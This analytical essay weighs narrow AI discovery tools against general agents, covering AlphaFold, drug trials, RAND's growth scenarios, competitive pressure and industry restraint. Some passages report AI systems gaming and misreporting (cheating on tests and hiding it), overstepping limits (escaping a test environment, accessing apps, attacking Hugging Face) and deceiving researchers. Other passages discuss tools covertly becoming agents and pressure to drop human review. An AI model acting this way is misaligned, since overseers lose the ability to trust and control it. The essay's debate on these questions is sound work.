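AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in late 2020, is the strongest candidate for a narrow system that has transformed a science. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, and scientists have published only about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, often about as accurately as an experiment. A free database now holds more than 200 million predictions, and AlphaFold's creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

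Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used the 2021 release of AlphaFold's predictions as a natural experiment. They studied about 570,000 well-documented proteins. About 8% already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little to what scientists knew about them. Most of the others gained a structure almost immediately. If research on the two groups would otherwise have grown at similar rates, a later difference in growth is probably AlphaFold's effect. Papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on the solved ones, depending on the method of counting, and by 2024 the difference was 35 to 40%. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also conclude that AlphaFold has redirected research.

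AlphaFold has not replaced laboratory work. The number of new experimental structures hardly changed after 2021, because experimenters began to use its predictions as a starting point. One common method for interpreting X-ray data needs a rough model of the protein, which used to come from a similar protein with a known structure. By the end of the study period, scientists using this method started from an AlphaFold prediction in more than half of the cases where no such protein was available.

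Hill and Stein found no sign that the effect had reached medicine. Early in drug development, researchers test which molecules bind to a protein, and in three years these tests did not shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is noisy, and companies keep much of this work private. Such testing had plenty of room to grow, since as many as 4,500 proteins may be suitable drug targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. The most likely explanation is that knowing a protein's shape is not enough for a company to invest in it as a drug target. Somebody must first show, through experiments in cells and animals, that the protein matters in a disease.

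Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists who build on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than others in the field, but published only about 2.5% more papers. Papers that cite AlphaFold were about twice as likely as others to be cited by clinical research, although the scientists who used it saw no such increase across their work as a whole. These are associations, and productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. That would help explain why AlphaFold's users submitted so many more structures while the field's total stayed flat. Google DeepMind (2025) cites the increase of over 40% in submissions as evidence of AlphaFold's impact, but the flat total is a better guide to how many experimental structures the field gained.

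Good evidence of this kind is scarce. A much-discussed November 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, reported on AI's effects on research, but MIT has said that it has no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) referred to the paper and now carries an editor's note for that reason.

AlphaFold is a predictor without an automatic verifier, so it supports Aguirre's claim better than it supports premise 4. A programme that funded only discovery systems with automatic verifiers would not have funded AlphaFold.

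### AI-designed drugs in trials

Insilico Medicine, a company that uses generative AI to develop drugs, designed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026, the company announced that a first patient had received a dose in what it calls the world's first Phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Phase III trials are the large tests that regulators usually require before they approve a drug.

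Two days earlier, *Nature Biotechnology* had published new results from a smaller trial of the same drug. *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the researchers applied six "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's age from proteins in the body, and found that the drug may reverse predicted ageing. TechSpot's headline, *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* (2026), goes further than the evidence. An ageing clock is a learned scoring model, and a lower score doesn't establish that anyone will live longer or breathe more easily, so longer trials are needed to test both.

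O'Sullivan also mentions several AI-designed cancer drugs now in trials, and an AI-designed vaccine that researchers had tested successfully in people by June 2026. These cases are encouraging, but they don't show whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others, which matters much more than how quickly a computer designed them.

### Why testing limits any faster generator

Suppose a drug costs $1 million to design and $100 million to test in people, and one drug in ten passes. Each success then costs an average of $101 million ÷ 0.1 = $1.01 billion. If AI made the design free, a success would still cost $1 billion. If AI instead doubled the pass rate, the cost would fall to $505 million. In medicine, a generator is therefore valuable mainly if it produces better candidates, since producing more of them or making them cheaper to design hardly helps.

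The same goes for time. If designing a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, a generator that worked instantly would cut the total from 12 years to eight, whether it was a narrow network or the most capable general agent.

Scientists already notice this effect. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Scientists also spend much of the saved time checking AI output, according to *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (Campus Technology, 2026), and AI helps them less in the laboratory, according to *Why AI is speeding up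 scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026). The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and Google has an interest in a high figure. The growing backlog is more convincing because reporting it does little to promote AI.

A study by OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use, and neither shortens an experiment.

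General agents might have an advantage in the testing itself, because they could recruit patients, run laboratory robots and prepare documents for regulators, while a program that only proposes molecules could not. But no agent can find out in a month how patients will fare over two years. Narrow models could also help at this stage, for example by predicting which molecules will be toxic before anyone pays for a trial.

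So far, agents have not removed the bottleneck of verifying discoveries. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence from automated laboratories and concludes that verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one. AI agents have designed small antibody-like proteins that bind to variants of the Covid virus, and have suggested new uses for existing drugs that laboratory tests confirmed. In every case, people chose the problem and ran the experiments. As of July 2026, no system had made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without human help. One widely cited project had to publish a correction because the compounds it had presented as new were new only to its prediction platform. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls validation the biggest question that research agents raise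 for science funders.

When many ideas are waiting to be tested, it is important to choose well among them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the choice should depend on how plausible each idea is, what the test costs and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. People, or a general model whose judgement they trust, still have to make that choice.

Much of the delay in developing cures comes from testing, which weakens the case that avoiding general agents would delay cures by decades but also limits what narrow systems can deliver. Testing slows discovery least where a computer can do it, which is why discovery with automatic verifiers has gone furthest in mathematics and software. AlphaEvolve, for example, recovered computing capacity for Google.

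Codreanu and colleagues also examined 15 million exchanges with Gemini, along with more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. They found that scientists use language models for coding, general analysis and writing, together with specialised models for predictions and generating data. Removing the general models could therefore make the specialised ones less useful. A policy against general agents would avoid this problem if it still allowed general models that only assist people.

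### Tool World and Agent World

The best-known attempt to put a price on doing without agents is Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Tobias Sytsma compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can also do the work of people, and can multiply. The two economies produce their output as follows:

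Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI workers, each of which does the work of ω people. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so doubling the workforce raises output by about 57% at once (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57), and by 100% if capital then doubles as well. In Tool World the workforce grows only as fast as the population, at well under 1% a year. In Agent World, companies can enlarge it by buying computers:

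N = χ × C

C is the stock of computing hardware, and χ is the number of AI workers that one unit of hardware can run. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on new hardware each year. The price of hardware falls by 15% a year, so a dollar in 2045 buys about 26 times as much hardware as in 2025. Sometime between 2026 and 2030, χ also begins to rise as hardware gets cheaper, to represent AI workers helping to create more AI workers. In the strongest version, χ also rises 26-fold, so a dollar in 2045 pays for more than 600 times as many AI workers as in 2025.

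Technology improves through research, and in both worlds new ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows. In Tool World, AI raises each human researcher's output by 10% to 90%. In Agent World, AI systems are researchers themselves, each as productive as one to 20 people. The main difference is that the number of AI researchers can grow very fast.

Nobody knows the true values of many of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values from wide ranges.

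| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (economy without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's annual growth rate is on average 3.8 percentage points higher than Tool World's, and the median gap is 2.6 points. In about 2% of runs Agent World does slightly worse, because its AI workers are inefficient and hardware is scarce. The report's table of results shows Agent World's economy in 2045 as 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, though the text gives figures ranging from three to nearly four times.

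### What a typical run looks like

An economy that grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than another ends up about 2.1 times as large after 20 years (1.038^20 ≈ 2.1), not 3.6 times. But an average growth advantage of 3.8 points and an average size ratio of 3.6 can both be right, because compounding makes a few very fast runs raise the average size far more than the average growth rate.

Ten invented runs show how this works. In nine, the gap is 2.6 points and Agent World's economy ends up 1.7 times as large as Tool World's. In the tenth, the gap is 14.6 points and Agent World's economy ends up 15 times as large. The average gap is 3.8 points, the same as in Sytsma's results, but the average size ratio is 3.0. In some of Sytsma's real runs, Agent World's economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger. In a set of 1,000 runs, a single run with a ratio of 1,000 would add 1 to the average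 ratio.

The median gap of 2.6 points better represents a typical run, and it implies an economy about 1.7 times as large by 2045, which would still be an extraordinary gain. But the 3.6 figure depends heavily on runs that Sytsma treats with caution. The gap is also most sensitive to χ, and the highest value he tried for χ is 1,000 times the lowest.

In Agent World, growth improves only a little when AI systems make up less than a quarter of researchers, and dramatically when they make up more than 90%. If that is right, a country that allowed a few agents into its laboratories as a cautious compromise would get little of the benefit.

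### How much safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth a single sum of 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP (a country's total annual output) to make up for its slower growth until 2045. The low end applies to a very risk-averse planner, who gives little weight to a small chance of enormous wealth. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

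If preventing one death is worth $10 million, similar to the values US government agencies use, then the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, more than 100 times the country's GDP of about $30 trillion. By this rough calculation, forgoing agents until 2045 would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by at least 1 to 2.5 percentage points, or about 2 to 7 points with the larger sums. People who disagree about whether to build general agents usually differ by much more than this in their estimates of the danger, so a better growth model would resolve few of their disagreements.

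### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, which advocates of narrow systems doubt. He states this assumption and presents the results as an upper limit on the economic benefit. The model leaves out unemployment, political resistance and any direct limit on the supply of electricity. It also assumes that AI workers can perfectly replace people in every job. If some jobs still needed a human, those jobs would hold back the rest of the economy, and Agent World would grow more slowly. The model could err in the other direction too, because agents could be far more productive than Sytsma allows and their lead might keep growing after 2045.

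The treatment of tools is harder to defend. Tools add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which makes the economy about 3% larger after 20 years. The effect is this small because tools in the equations help researchers but do nothing directly for nurses, accountants or builders.

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think this is too low. In its survey of American adults, a third of workers said AI saves them at least an hour a week, including 9% who said it saves them eight hours or more. Averaged over all workers, this is at least 0.96 hours a week, or about 2.4% of a 40-hour week. Not all saved time becomes output, workers may exaggerate, and some of them probably use agents. Even so, the time workers say they already save is close to the model's whole gain from tools by 2045.

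This omission matters less for verifier-gated discovery. A proof search or an algorithm search does little for a nurse's daily work either, so the benefits of such searches would come mostly through better technology, as in Sytsma's equations. But Tool World is still a poor match because it ties AI's contribution to the number of human researchers. Ten times as much hardware can run ten times as many proof searches without ten times as many mathematicians. A closer match, which neither of Sytsma's scenarios describes, would be an economy in which AI multiplies research, as in Agent World, while people still do the ordinary work. That economy would probably grow faster than Tool World, but slow experiments and the shortage of good verifiers would keep it well short of Agent World.

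### Research or ordinary work?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute roughly 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development (R&D) and another 0.2 to public R&D, or about a fifth of the growth in total. About half of the growth came from workers having more and better equipment, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so a machine that can do ordinary work has a much larger market than one that can only do R&D.

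They add that research is hard to automate. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six need just abstract reasoning, and only one of those six was among the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of a scientist's job, it will be able to do most other people's jobs too. This argument is about replacing scientists, but a discovery system only has to do one part of their work.

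Research probably contributes more in the long run than their figure of a fifth. Companies buy better equipment partly because research has made it worth buying. In standard growth models, including one with Sytsma's α of 0.35, each point of growth from better technology eventually leads to about half a point more from extra capital (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54). That would raise R&D's contribution from 0.4 to about 0.6 points a year, or nearly a third of the total. Ordinary work would still account for far more of the potential gain.

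*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives other reasons to expect more from research. AI companies may automate their own research early, because researchers' salaries are high, few regulations apply and the companies know the work well. One excellent research idea can also make up for a hundred bad ones, whereas a surgeon needs to be reliable every time. This favours systems that generate many candidates and discard the failures. The reply adds that research on chips, weapons and AI itself could matter more for national power than growth across the whole economy. This is awkward for advocates of narrow systems, because it suggests that governments may place the highest value on discoveries in the most dangerous fields.

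Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate all R&D, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Discovery systems that rely on automatic verifiers would add much less, because they cover only problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. If they doubled the contribution of all American R&D, which is a generous assumption, growth would rise by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points a year, and output would be about 8 to 13% higher after 20 years. In a $30 trillion economy, that is worth between $2.4 trillion and $3.8 trillion a year, far more than almost any plausible research budget. The 8 to 13% gain is still a small fraction of the 70% gap between Agent World and Tool World in a typical run.

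GDP is a poor measure of some of the things people most want from science. A comment under the reply notes that a cure for cancer would be worth much more to humanity than its effect on the economy. Better hurricane forecasts save lives but hardly show up in growth figures, and few mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for its economic benefits. Someone who cares mainly about health and knowledge can therefore accept most of Erdil and Barnett's argument and still prefer narrow systems. Of these examples, though, an automatic verifier can confirm only the mathematical proof.

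## Whether competition pushes developers back to general agents

The second half of Premise 5 is harder to satisfy than the first. A funder can pay for narrow systems for a few years, but the companies that use them will keep comparing them with general agents, and so will their competitors. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a world of tools is a "highly unstable equilibrium" because agents get more done when nobody has to approve each step, and become more intelligent by choosing what to learn from.

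### Waiting for a person

The first advantage follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some steps get faster. Suppose human review takes a share h of the original time, and a machine now does everything else s times as fast as before. Then:

total speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The speed-up stays below 1/h, however large s becomes. In Branwen's example of high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for 50% of the time per decision, a better algorithm can at most double the firm's speed. If the overseer accounts for 10%, the limit is tenfold.

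| Share of the original time spent on review | Speed of the machine's part | Total speed-up with review | Further speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 50% | 100 times | 2.0 times | 101 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 9.2 times | 12 times |

The last column shows why the pressure grows. A company with a slow machine gains little by removing a quick review, but as the machine gets faster, the review takes up a larger share of the total time. At some point the company may do better by replacing the reviewer with an AI that makes worse decisions but makes them much faster.

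Human review can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing between moves that several programs suggested. Branwen writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing the openings.

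### A verifier in place of the reviewer

This argument mostly doesn't apply to verifier-gated discovery during the search itself, because a program does the reviewing. The written versions of Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis were more than 250,000 pages long. A mathematician would need 34 years to read them at 20 pages a day, while the fastest checker took just over three minutes. A competitor who skipped the check would save only those three minutes, and nobody would believe the proof.

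OpenAI used thousands of general agents in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations and still spent 17 hours formalizing the result in Lean. Competition gave the company a reason to use a more general generator but no reason to give up the verifier, so the verifier is probably the most durable part of the proposal.

People still have to choose the problem, write the specification and put the answer to use. Suppose a company spends a week deciding what to optimise and how to score it, two weeks searching, and a week installing the result. Even if the search became instantaneous, the project would still take two weeks, so faster search can at most double the company's speed. An agent that chose its own problems and installed its own solutions could remove that limit. But the company would lose much of the protection a verifier provides, because a verifier can't check whether a problem was worth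 solving or whether its specification left something out.

Competition should favour general agents most in fields where people are the slow part of the remaining work, such as software and online business, and least where the slow part is a chemical reaction or a patient's recovery. A clinical trial, for example, takes just as long however quickly a company designed the drug.

### Choosing what to learn from

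Branwen's second argument is that agency improves a system's answers as well as its actions. Suppose a chemical is harmless below some concentration and toxic above it, and a scientist wants to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing concentrations at random would take about 1,000 tests. Starting in the middle and using each result to halve the remaining range would take only ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

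Branwen finds the same benefit at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training it can choose which examples to study next, and another program can choose its design. AlphaGo first learned by predicting the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which led it to positions that didn't appear in any human game.

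Branwen also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions. This holds under certain conditions, mainly that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Branwen accepts that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing to train. The argument also covers only performance. An agent that could limit itself to answering questions may not do so, and its owner has to pay for supervision and any damage.

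The examples show that Branwen uses "agency" very broadly. The procedure for finding the toxic concentration is a few lines of code. AlphaProof already selects which branches of a proof to explore, and AlphaEvolve selects which past programs to build on. Narrow systems can have most of the benefits on Branwen's list without the ability to take actions such as sending email.

The second argument is most convincing when the useful choices lie outside the program, such as which paper to read, which dataset to buy or which experiment to run, because general agents have an advantage in making them. In mathematics, a stored copy of the literature provides much of the outside information a program needs. In biology, the missing information often doesn't exist until somebody does an experiment, so a system that can order experiments will learn things that a system with a fixed dataset can't. A narrow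 program can choose the next experiment from a fixed menu, as in a robot laboratory, but it can't determine whether the menu is wrong.

Language models fit the argument only partly. They get most of their knowledge by predicting existing text, the sort of passive learning Branwen expected to fall behind. Developers then train them to act. But GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could imitate agents convincingly after only this passive training. Until then, Branwen had thought the danger of a tool that plans like an agent was mostly theoretical.

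### Agents that nobody set out to build

A tool might also become an agent for reasons other than competition. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, offers what he calls a somewhat weaker argument for this. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anyone else involved. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of a complicated scheme, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

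A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that people can ask a tool to do one finite thing and stop, just as Google Maps gives a route to one town and no others. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Each is right about some outputs. A travel route or a Lean proof can't contain a scheme to build an agent, except perhaps as a hidden message, but a business plan can. Another commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent "because each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This can happen without any scheming, and it is probably the more likely way for a discovery system to become an agent. A team might let the generator look things up, then install packages, then start its own follow-up searches.

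Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, see training as the cause. In an online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, they argue that developers can't simply choose to make an AI a docile tool, because they grow AIs through training instead of designing them piece by piece. They say that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and that long, difficult tasks require it to take more initiative. They cite OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating.

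All their examples are general language models. AlphaProof's developers also used reinforcement learning, on millions of problems, and it became much better at proofs, but it could still only suggest the next step. Training for effectiveness produces broad agency only if the system has broad abilities and something to act on. The argument does apply to a system in which a general model generates outputs that must pass a verifier, and the best results in mathematics now come from general models.

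If Anyone Builds It also gives a simpler reason to expect agents: AI companies are building them on purpose because customers want them and investors are excited about them. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Branwen also points to demand, arguing that people would rather arrive without driving than get good advice on which route to drive.

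### Two developers and one shared disaster

A simple model shows why a developer might switch to agents even if it takes the danger seriously. Two companies both build narrow systems. Either can switch to general agents and gain G, but each switch adds a probability q of a disaster that hurts everyone. A company that considers only its own interests will switch if:

G > q × (its own loss in the disaster)

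This condition doesn't include the loss to everyone else. Switching is a mistake for society if q times everyone's loss is larger than everyone's gain, and that can easily be true even when the company profits.

In RAND's growth model, agents add roughly three percentage points to annual growth, so a country that gets them a year late would be about 3% poorer in each later year than it could have been. Over 20 years, without discounting, the loss adds up to about 60% of one year's GDP, or $18 trillion for the United States.

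Suppose a company could capture 1% of this $18 trillion by switching a year early, so that G is $180 billion, and that a disaster would destroy the company's value of $2 trillion. It will switch if q is below 9%. For the country, the disaster would cost $3,400 trillion by the earlier valuation of American lives, so switching is worthwhile only if q is below about 0.5%. Between those two figures, the company will switch even though the country should expect a net loss. If q is 2%, for example, the company expects to lose $40 billion and gain $180 billion, while the country expects to lose $68 trillion and gain $18 trillion.

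The company's owners and staff would also die in such a disaster, but counting their lives lowers the company's threshold only slightly. At $10 million each, 10,000 employees add $100 billion to its loss, which lowers the threshold from 9% to about 8.6%. National governments have a weaker form of the same problem. A government that counted only its own citizens would accept a risk of up to 0.5%. If it placed the same value on the lives of all 8 billion people in the world, the limit would be about 0.02%.

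So far the rival hasn't mattered. Now suppose that $150 billion of the $180 billion is business taken from the other company, and keep q at 2%. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

| | B stays with narrow systems | B switches to agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays with narrow systems** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −190, B: +140 |
| **A switches to agents** | A: +140, B: −190 | A: −50, B: −50 |

A and B each do better by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and end up $50 billion worse off than if neither had. Both would welcome a binding agreement. If none of the gain came at the rival's expense, however, both would end up $100 billion better off by switching, and neither would want an agreement even though the country's losses would be enormous. Whether developers ask for shared limits therefore depends partly on how much of their profit comes from beating each other.

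The model is crude. It treats q as known, but companies disagree widely about it, and the most optimistic one will switch first. Adding competitors makes it more likely that at least one will switch. If ten companies each independently have a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. The model also leaves out reputation, conscience and law. A law that made developers pay for more of the damage would raise their loss in the condition above, and a cap on computing power could make switching impossible.

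### Where the money has gone

OpenAI said that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. That autumn, Harmonic and Axiom, two of the best-funded start-ups in machine-checked mathematics, announced investment rounds of $120 million and $64 million. Together, the rounds equalled three or four days of OpenAI's revenue at that rate. Revenue is different from investment, and most of OpenAI's revenue had nothing to do with scientific discovery, but its size helps to explain how the company could put thousands of agents on the Millennium Prize problems after hearing a rumour. Public funding for the alternatives is also small by comparison, with £59 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and CAN$300 million for LawZero.

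General models have a commercial advantage that does not depend on autonomy. Branwen quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that special-purpose software for every job in a modern economy would take so long to write that some of the jobs would have changed before it was finished. A company that sells only proofs has far fewer customers than one with a general model, which can sell the same model to lawyers, programmers and mathematicians and use the income from lawyers and programmers to pay for work on mathematics.

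The start-ups' stated goals suggest that they feel this pressure. Axiom presents its AI mathematician as the first step towards a self-improving, superintelligent reasoner. Math Inc, which builds agents that translate mathematics into Lean, says it wants to create "verified superintelligence". Harmonic's stated aim, "mathematical superintelligence", is narrower and fits the proposal better. Some of this language is meant for investors, and slogans are weak evidence of what a company will build. Still, if Axiom and Math Inc see checked mathematics as a route to something much broader, a funder who wants them to stay narrow would have to make that a condition of funding.

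Drexler expects the opposite, that narrow services will win because they do each job better and more cheaply. Hurricane forecasting shows that this can happen, and the weather model's developers have no obvious reason to give it more autonomy. But Google DeepMind also builds Gemini and can fund the weather model from a much larger business. Narrow systems can clearly survive alongside general ones, but there is much less evidence that they can replace them.

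### A shelved model

Competition does not always force developers to release a more capable agent. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was not safe enough. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, though, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

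This model's greater autonomy should have made it more valuable, but it came with behaviour that made OpenAI unwilling to sell the model. This is a problem for the argument that agents always outperform tools, because customers may not want an agent that uses their applications without permission. But OpenAI did not offer a tool instead. It had released three other GPT-6 models that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The episode suggests that companies will hold back an agent they can't control well enough while they work on a better one.

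OpenAI had also begun to call for a slower race. On 9 September, four days after its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Axios published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would involve a sacrifice and thought it worth making. The company later disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models that month, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

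The request makes more sense if OpenAI believes much of the benefit of going faster comes at its competitors' expense, since a company that expected to gain from the race whatever its rivals did would have little reason to ask. OpenAI could also be seeking good publicity, or rules that suit the market leader. The pause is better evidence than the statements because the company gave something up, although OpenAI is the only source for how much.

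### Limits on intelligence

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next fragment of text, expressed as a number of equally likely options. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on private code excluded from their training. The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had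 reached a concrete milestone.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They also write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since each limit would hold until a developer passed a safety test, but Altman and Brockman name no outside body that would judge whether a company had passed.

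Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These measures slow development, but only slightly. If a company trains a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait makes each generation take about 8% longer.

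Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied to the perplexity proposal for the company on 4 December. As The Rupture Brief explains, each company measures perplexity on its own code, so their scores can't be compared. Kaplan also warned that if companies limited only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, around 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability because of differences in their later training.

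Kaplan's objection is especially important for advocates of narrow systems. Pretraining mainly gives a model knowledge, and reinforcement learning is the stage in which developers teach it to pursue goals and use tools. A safety agreement that limited only pretraining could therefore leave companies competing on agency, the property these advocates fear most, and result in models with less knowledge but more agency.

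None of the measures by OpenAI or Anthropic directs money towards narrow systems. Both companies want to build general agents more slowly or more safely. Their conduct still weakens the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, at least for weeks or months and among a few leading companies. It doesn't show that the restraint would last if a rival caught up.

### Whether markets and law reward control

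In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect a better outcome than a race to the bottom. They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which people can keep under control without drastic intervention. They expect its economic effects to take decades, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems.

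Competition affects safety differently in different industries. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison. In aviation and self-driving cars, it is usually clear who caused an accident and who is liable, so a company with unsafe products loses money. In social media, the harm is spread out and hard to trace, and the market has rewarded safety much less. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that there was a race to build nuclear weapons but no comparable race to build nuclear power stations, because people who lived near the stations would suffer from an accident and their opposition held the industry back. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and doesn't require a pause in AI development.

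They do agree with Branwen that if a person has to approve every decision, the person will either approve them without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. They propose other forms of control, including monitoring and limits on what a system can access. A strict verifier fits this approach well because it provides control without making anyone wait.

In the two-company model, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument amounts to the claim that a company's own loss is larger than it looks, because customers leave, courts award damages and regulators intervene. This is persuasive for ordinary accidents, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits it. It is less persuasive for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it, because a company can't lose more than it has. They don't think such disasters are likely enough to justify drastic measures, so their disagreement with Yudkowsky and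 Soares is mostly about q.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their central claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves society many opportunities to intervene between a new capability and its effects. Part of this claim is hard to square with the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Nobody had deployed the models yet, so pressure from customers had no chance to work. Hugging Face also could not tell at first whose models were responsible, and companies have much less reason to be careful when nobody can trace the damage to them.

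## How investment could be steered towards narrow systems

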